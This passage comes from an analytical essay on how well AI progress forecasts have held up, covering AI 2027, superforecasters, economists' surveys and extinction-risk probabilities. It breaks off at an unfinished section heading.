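Even so, the panel's question for 2027 will resolve as "no". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, noticed this rule and gave 2027 a probability of 2 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Mayland will score 0.0004, which is almost perfect. But an official who read the 2 percent as the chance of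 AI proving such a theorem before 2028 would have been badly misled.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a scenario, but they state that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. They also say that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected that reality would probably move more slowly than the story.

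AI progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published, but OpenAI took six months to reach that value. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

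In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028.

The clearest misses concern politics and public opinion. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026. The forecasters concede that this does not seem to have happened, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The forecasters call public attention to AI their biggest error. They say they may have chosen a poor measure, because the survey they used shows no change even though AI seems to them much more prominent than a year ago. They may be right, but people rarely examine a measure as closely when it confirms their prediction.

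Self-grading has some advantages. The forecasters know what they meant, they published their figures item by item, and they listed their failures. But they also decide what to count. In the first grading, they averaged over categories and got 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Using the 15 individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred to average over categories, though this gave lower figures, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the total.

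Their result for time horizons depended heavily on the baseline they chose. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when they compared it with a typical run of their model, but 0.66 times when they compared it with the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. They also dropped older predictions from the August grading, including the one for SWE-bench that had gone badly, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

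Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct on revenue, data-centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory change. Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that divides the scenario into 66 testable claims. Until recently, it showed progress at about 70 percent of the predicted pace.

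A plain count of hits is harder to interpret. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether 48 percent is a good record depends on how difficult the forecasts were, and without probabilities nobody can tell. A forecaster can always raise the score by predicting that the sun will rise. (The AI 2027 forecasters admit that one passage they graded as correct had already been true when they published it.)

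### Radiologists and robotaxis

Some well-known forecasts have erred in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would obviously read scans better than they could. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. Hospitals adopted AI tools for reading scans but kept hiring radiologists, and American hospitals still complained of a shortage well into the 2020s.

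A forecast of AI's capability was not enough to justify Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program could outperform them on many kinds of scan and still leave them plenty to do. The advice would also have been hard to reverse. Radiologists take years to train, so a country that had closed its training programmes in 2016 would have had too few in the 2020s and no quick way to get more.

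In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that driverless cars provided only about 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States in the last quarter of 2024. Waymo provided all of those trips.

Growth from such a small base can still be fast, but forecasters disagree about how fast. The expert panel's median forecast is 7.3 percent of trips in 2027 and 20 percent in 2030. To reach the 2027 figure, the share would have to double about every eight months. Mayland assumes it will double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030, because he expects regulations and the need to expand city by city to slow growth even as the technology improves. The forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked against the actual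 share.

Musk and Hinton are not unusual among people who make bold public predictions. The Ledger has settled five such predictions and lists only one, olympiad gold, as a hit. The misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. Todd is less critical of the companies' leaders and estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two assessments are compatible because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

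### Are social effects harder to forecast?

Most errors in forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have been underestimates. Experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, and even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey guessed too low on hacking and computer use. SWE-bench is the main exception.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have erred in both directions. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected. Todd reports that superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI assisted 5.7 percent of work at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4 percent most of the panel had expected. But public concern rose much less than respondents to the 2025 survey predicted, and radiologists kept their jobs. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected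 no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

Kokotajlo's older forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, appears to have been more accurate about technology than about propaganda and persuasion. Written in 2021, it covered the next five years year by year. Nardo finds that its technical claims largely held up. It predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, and it gave a good estimate of the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological camps, and chatbots that would change people's political views. Kokotajlo now says he was largely wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion.

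Nardo argues that forecasters did well on capability because they took steady trends seriously, and that no such trend exists for what a president will think of AI or how voters will respond to an accident. Epoch AI similarly notes that respondents to its survey had much less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. If they are right, better data should improve forecasts of AI revenue and use at work, but it would help less in predicting a decision that a few people in one government make.

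### Beyond five years

Five-year forecasts as detailed as Kokotajlo's are rare. People remember his partly because so much of it came true, and nobody keeps a list of the informal forecasts from 2021 that turned out to be wrong.

Much of the record for longer-range forecasts consists of famous quotations. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The archive shows that eminent researchers have been wrong by decades, but it can't show how often such forecasts fail because it includes only failures.

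Researchers have also recently made forecasts that were decades too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, which is 28 years after the Riemann proof.

Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasts in surveys have also moved steadily earlier. Forecasters who had already taken full account of the evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that respondents reacted too slowly. This doesn't prove that the newest dates are right, and the surveys differed in their respondents and, somewhat, in the milestones they covered.

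So far, accuracy over two years has not shown whose twenty-year forecasts officials should trust. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later.

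More skilful forecasters may not solve the problem either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. This matched an earlier estimate, relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, that bots would overtake people in late 2026. Alexander says researchers still need to find out how far that success extends to other kinds of question. A ministry can now get a good forecast of next year's events cheaply, but it would have to wait twenty years to learn whether the same system is any good at twenty-year forecasts.

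The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, experts gave a 9 percent probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1 percent.

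## What makes a forecast solid enough to act on?

An official who has to decide this year can't wait to see whether a forecast for 2045 comes true, but can examine how the forecaster arrived at it. Five questions are useful here. How far does the forecast reach beyond its data? How many untested steps separate the measurements from the conclusion? How much does the forecast change if one assumption changes? Do independent methods agree? Does the forecaster have a scored record on similar questions? A forecast can do badly on all five tests and still come true, but a decision that depends on it is much closer to a gamble.

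### Reach and record

Six years of data are a better guide to next year than to 2040, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how much better. It models technological progress as a "random walk with drift", like someone who tries to walk the same distance every minute but also stumbles forwards or backwards at random. Each minute starts from wherever the last one ended, so the stumbles accumulate.

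In the model, the walker's position is the logarithm of a technology's cost, because a steady percentage improvement then becomes a step of constant size. Each year's change is a fixed average amount plus a random shock of typical size s. The forecaster does not know the true average, so they take the average change over m years of data and project it h years ahead.

This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks keep arriving, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, h years of them contribute s²h to the variance of the error. The estimated average is also slightly off. Its variance is s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the h years, which contributes h² × s²/m. Together these give

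error variance = s²(h + h²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this. With six years of data (m = 6), it grows as follows.

| Years ahead (h) | New shocks (h) | Misjudged average (h²/m) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1s |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5s |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 6s |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Beyond that point, the error in the estimated average is the larger of the two, and doubling the length of the forecast nearly doubles the total error.

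Suppose, hypothetically, that yearly growth in AI time horizons typically differs from its average by half a doubling. With six years of data, the typical error three years ahead is about one doubling, so if the forecast is 40 hours, the actual time horizon could easily be 20 or 80. Twelve years ahead, the typical error is three doublings, so the forecast could easily be eight times too high or too low. The real figure for AI may be larger, since Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to improve more erratically.

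The formula also shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using only recent data. In January 2026, a forecaster could choose between METR's doubling time since 2019, based on about seven years of models, and its much shorter doubling time since 2024, based on two. For a forecast twelve years ahead, the typical error is 5.7s with seven years of data and 9.2s with two. Testing more models within those two years would not help, because in a random walk the estimated average change depends only on the first and last points. But if something about AI development changed in 2024, the older data are misleading, and the formula cannot be used to determine whether it did. Longer records generally gave smaller errors for the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied.

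Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to twenty years ahead, each using only the data available at a past date, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted. They could account for the difference by allowing good and bad years to come in runs. A forecaster who has to estimate s from the same few years of data should widen the range further, by about 29 percent when m is 6.

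The model also holds the average rate of improvement constant. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in their trends, so the measured errors reflect ordinary breaks, but the formula cannot predict a particular one, such as a chip shortage or a new way of training AI. The choice of technologies probably also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave out nuclear power. The data also measure costs, whereas most AI forecasts concern abilities. Officials should therefore treat the formula's estimate of forecast error as a minimum.

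### Untested steps

A labour ministry wants to know about jobs, but a trend in AI time horizons leads to net job losses only if four things happen: the trend continues, the systems can do the work outside a test, employers adopt them, and the jobs lost outnumber the jobs created. If a forecaster thinks each step is 80 percent likely, given the ones before, the chance of all four is only 41 percent.

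(Critics can abuse this arithmetic. Splitting the same forecast into ten steps at 80 percent each brings it down to 11 percent, and there may be other routes to the same outcome. It helps more to ask which steps anyone has tested than to count them.)

Economists' forecasts show how much one extra step can matter. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first with no assumption about the pace of AI progress and then assuming that AI advances rapidly. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

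Even if it happened, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in the general forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. These are large changes, but the American economy has grown that fast before. AI specialists in industry and policy, answering the same question, expected growth of 5.3 percent.

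The economists expected so little mainly because new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, respondents who forecast the highest growth by 2030 tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles. Both groups are predicting what happens after such AI exists, and nobody has yet observed an economy that has it.

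Karger and colleagues then measured where the uncertainty came from. They calculated how much a forecast would vary if one picked an economist at random and then picked one of the futures that economist thinks possible. For growth in 2030, nearly 84 percent of this variation came from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

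This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about the AI itself. But the contradiction may be overstated, because two economists could both accept the rapid scenario yet expect quite different AI systems, and the calculation would count their disagreement as one about economics. It also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it would count a dispute over which of those was coming the same way. Still, another result also weighs against Cunningham's argument, since a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than these respondents did, yet made similar economic forecasts.

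If Karger and colleagues are roughly right, most of the disagreement among a finance ministry's economists would remain even if they all agreed on when powerful AI will arrive.

### Changing one assumption

A simple way to test a model is to change one input to a value a reasonable critic would choose, run it again, and see whether the forecast changes much. Some of the curves fitted to time horizons would fail this test, because a small change in how fast the doubling time shrinks moves the forecast date by years.

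Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match the human brain. It put AGI at around 2050. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes to the model's biological assumptions can move its date by decades.

How far the date moves also depends on the other inputs. Suppose two modellers' estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 1,000. If the computing power used to train AI quadruples every year, it grows by that factor in about five years, but if it doubles only every two years, that takes about twenty. The dispute therefore matters fairly little while spending on computing keeps rising quickly, but becomes serious if spending stops rising.

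A large shift in a forecast does not always matter to a decision. If a ministry is choosing a policy that will last ten years, a shift in the forecast date from 2060 to 2080 makes little difference, but a shift from 2029 to 2034 could change the choice.

The wording of a question is also an assumption, and it can matter more than any number. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers running the survey asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted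 it.

The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance of the first milestone in 2047 and of the second in 2116, even though the two milestones sound almost the same. If anything, the second should come first, since a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can presumably do a surgeon's job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart. Only the first question asked respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering the second, they had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have thought about adoption despite being told not to. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not a fluke of one survey.

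Researchers' forecasts for the same milestone varied with the form of the answer. Those who named the year in which machine intelligence would become 50 percent likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put that point 34 years away.

In 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers to that point gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, it gave a 50% chance that all of them could be fully automated by 2116. A pensions ministry could cite the first date to argue for redesigning the whole system, or the second to argue for leaving it alone, but neither date is solid enough for that. The survey better supports a weaker claim, that researchers had come to expect these milestones sooner. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, the first by 13 years and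 the second by 48.

### Agreement between methods

Other forecasting methods have also shifted toward earlier dates. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Models based on computing power give earlier dates when analysts update them with recent data. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement about direction as a strong signal, although the dates still differ by more than a decade.

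Agreement between forecasting methods is stronger evidence when the methods could have gone wrong separately. Two thermometers in the same sunny window will agree, but both will read too high. AI forecasters read the same announcements and often one another's work, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. If a survey and a prediction market both move after a new model impresses everyone, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

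Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that people most often cite about the timing of AGI.

| Signal | Robustness | What it is evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | The physical resources available for training | AI needs computing power, but computing power alone does not produce ability |
| Investment | High | Companies' belief in near-term progress | Investors can be wrong, as in a bubble |
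| Forecasts moving earlier | High | The direction of opinion across several methods | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws | Medium | Whether models still improve predictably with more computing power and data | The pattern may end if training methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | One method's best guess | No track record, and great sensitivity to inputs |
| Economic effects | Low | Possible changes in output and jobs | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

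The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is. Sarma and colleagues state that the ratings do not measure how accurately a signal predicts any particular date. Signals can agree with one another without helping anyone predict when an event will happen.

The high rating for investment is the most debatable. Large technology companies are spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which gives them a reason to think carefully. But as Sarma and colleagues themselves point out, the companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence. A company might also invest because it fears what would happen if a rival got there first, even if it thinks that unlikely.

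The most robust signals in the ranking bear on questions that few policymakers are asking. An electricity planner can make fairly direct use of the trend in computing power, since data centres need electricity whether or not the models they train turn out to be intelligent. An official who wants to license large AI models needs to know what the models will be able to do and what harm would follow, and the trend is only a starting point for predicting either.

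### A score on similar questions

A forecaster's record is useful only if the old questions resemble the new one. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, because it is a single event that, on most definitions, has not happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. There is no evidence to settle whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

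Some long-range surveys include questions that can be checked early. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks as well as the two big milestones. The researchers they surveyed expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis about three years after the survey, in November 2026. This is a limited reason to suspect that 2047 is too late, because "every task" also includes physical work. The same researchers thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house, and a mathematical proof is weak evidence about that.

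If the forecaster has no record, it may still be possible to test the method on past data, as Farmer and Lafond did. A forecaster who extends a trend to 2032 can apply the same procedure to the data that existed in 2022 and compare its projection for 2026 with what happened. This test takes an afternoon and is much better than nothing, but it is weaker than a real record because the forecaster already knows the outcome and may have chosen, perhaps unintentionally, a procedure that gets 2026 right.

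### Two forecasts of unemployment

In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That forecast does badly on the tests. It does not extend an established trend, since Karger and colleagues describe the evidence of AI's effects on employment so far as mixed. One study found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but researchers who found a similar fall in Denmark could not link it strongly to companies' use of AI. Unemployment would reach 20 percent only if AI improved rapidly, companies adopted it rapidly and too few new jobs appeared, all within five years. Economists also disagree with the forecast, and their median for 2030 was 6 percent unemployment even in the rapid scenario.

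A ministry that makes no preparations because it expects 6 percent unemployment is also relying on a speculative forecast, even though 6 percent sounds cautious. The economists have decades of unemployment data, but none from an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Their forecast for that economy also depends on the untested assumptions that adoption will be slow and that people will find other work. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. No one's forecasts on this question have yet been checked against outcomes.

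## Can an untestable probability of catastrophe guide policy?

In 2030 anyone will be able to look up whether American unemployment reached 20 percent. A forecast of human extinction is much harder to check. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance can fairly say that the more likely outcome occurred.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. AI researchers call an estimate like this "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk also misreported the time frame as "by 2030", which makes the claim much bolder. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*,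 joked that anyone who finds the question too complicated can always make up a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a detailed case against these numbers two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction, because they think nobody can justify any particular number to a skeptic. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them.

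### Three ways to justify a probability

In their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, with a theory, or with a record of good forecasts.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they choose, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

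Even plentiful data may not support an estimate for an event far deadlier than any recorded. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become rarer in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, but titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a very slight bend in the trend could make the probability 1,000 times smaller.

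A theory can sometimes provide a probability for a catastrophe that no one has observed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability but point out that it concerns a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI starts from guesses about the brain's computing power and does not address loss of control.

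Multiplying several guesses together doesn't produce a theory either. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each one, which comes to 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones too.

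That leaves the forecaster's record, which can substitute for an explanation, but only on questions like those in the record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and now announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing for aliens because of that person's record on elections. They think AI extinction is just as unlike the questions on which forecasters have proved their skill.

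### The tournament's estimates

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

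The two groups' forecasts were closer for less extreme outcomes. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' summary, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. For extinction from any cause, their medians were 6 percent and 1 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind through discussion over four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that supported their existing views because their forecasts about 2100 could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which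 fits this explanation.

In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the tournament participants' written reasons. They had hoped to find models but found ordinary speculation. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet so that computers run faster.

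The answers also depend heavily on how the organisers ask the question. titotal quotes a survey in which 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2 percent. In a follow-up, the organisers mentioned unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled people towards tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may equally pull people towards numbers above 1 percent. At least one answer must be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and we can't tell which from the survey.

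Experts may be less suggestible than college graduates, but they disagree even more. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worry often comes first, because people who are already worried are more likely to join the field and then hear their worries repeated.

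### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another puts it at one in a million, we could not tell which to believe even if both had excellent track records. Their reason is that exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score under the usual scoring methods.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a higher score is better. The Brier score is a squared error, so a lower score is better.

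Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, but G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95 percent sure that F had the better score?

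The floor, ε, is 0.01 here. G's floor matters for only one event in a hundred, and even then G loses very little from it. The table omits constant factors.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's advantage on an event below the floor | ε, or 0.01 | ε², or 0.0001 |
| F's advantage averaged over all events | ε², or 0.0001 | ε³, or 0.000001 |
| Forecasts needed | 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion |

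The last row comes from comparing F's advantage with the error due to chance. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only if it is larger than that error. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, an advantage 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many forecasts to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration by looking at results. Most of the luck in their thought experiment comes from having F and G answer different questions. If F and G answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1 percent, so the luck on those questions cancels out. Under the same assumptions, detecting the exaggeration then takes about 100,000 forecasts with either score. If all the questions concern events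 with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough.

However, skill at forecasting the 1,000 questions would carry over to AI extinction only if the questions resembled it closely enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about past cases was that no such questions exist. The argument about scoring therefore adds less than its enormous numbers suggest. The tournament's record doesn't help either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found little relation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk.

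Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint about scores is that underestimating a rare event can be disastrous. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, which no later success can offset. They say that an unsure forecaster therefore does best to choose a number towards the top of the range. More exactly, as they explain in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10 percent or one in a million, the average is about 5 percent. That is the right number for a decision made by somebody that unsure, not an exaggeration, though it hides the forecaster's view that the risk is just as likely to be almost zero.

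### Whom the state has to convince

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a rule would burden some companies and researchers heavily and others not at all. If an official defends it by citing a forecaster's 10 percent probability of catastrophe, and the forecaster can't explain that number, the official has not justified the rule to the people it burdens.

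This principle weighs heavily against a ban, but much less against paying for a laboratory to test AI systems, since governments routinely fund uncertain research.

It is also unclear which side must justify its position. People who live beside a fireworks factory can reasonably demand that the owner show how the gunpowder is stored, without first proving that the factory will explode. Someone who fears extinction can make the same demand of an AI company, because the company exposes others to a risk they never accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that fireworks factories have exploded before. The dispute about legitimacy then depends on whether AI is more like the factory or an alien landing, which a probability estimate cannot settle.

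Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a p(doom) of 15 percent as techno-optimistic. In their view, forecasters' precise numbers start as vague fears, and policymakers interpret them just as vaguely.

### Pascal's wager

The standard way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by the value of the outcome. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 counts as a loss of $100. A policymaker adds up these figures for each option and picks the option with the best total.

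Weighing a loss by its probability goes wrong when the loss is enormous. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God very probably does not exist, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs every finite sacrifice. Some people reason similarly about human extinction, since it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning would make the risk of extinction everyone's top priority all the time, however small the risk. Even if only people alive today count, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which could make stopping AI development look clearly worthwhile.

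Gowers (2026), a mathematician, wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* about joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Nobody has measured how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, and Gowers admits to not knowing how worried to be. But the institute needs only some mathematicians' time and some money. If the true reduction were 10,000 times smaller, it would still save about 800 lives on average, so a modest project can be worthwhile even if the guess is very wrong. Using the same calculation to justify an irreversible policy that affected everybody would be much more dangerous.

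People sensibly insure their houses against risks smaller than 1 percent, so a risk of that size is not Pascalian in itself. The reasoning becomes Pascalian when the loss is so large that the conclusion would be the same at 1 percent and at one in a billion, because then no evidence about the probability could change anyone's mind. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. If there is a tiny chance that humanity will need advanced AI to survive a pandemic, delaying AI also carries a vast expected loss. When the probabilities on both sides are guesses, multiplying them by the losses can't show which policy is safer.

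*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how large a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, rather than relying on its own scenarios, which use what it calls rough numerical guesses. An official can work out this limit without believing any forecaster, but it depends on how the official values growth and human survival.

### What explicit numbers are good for

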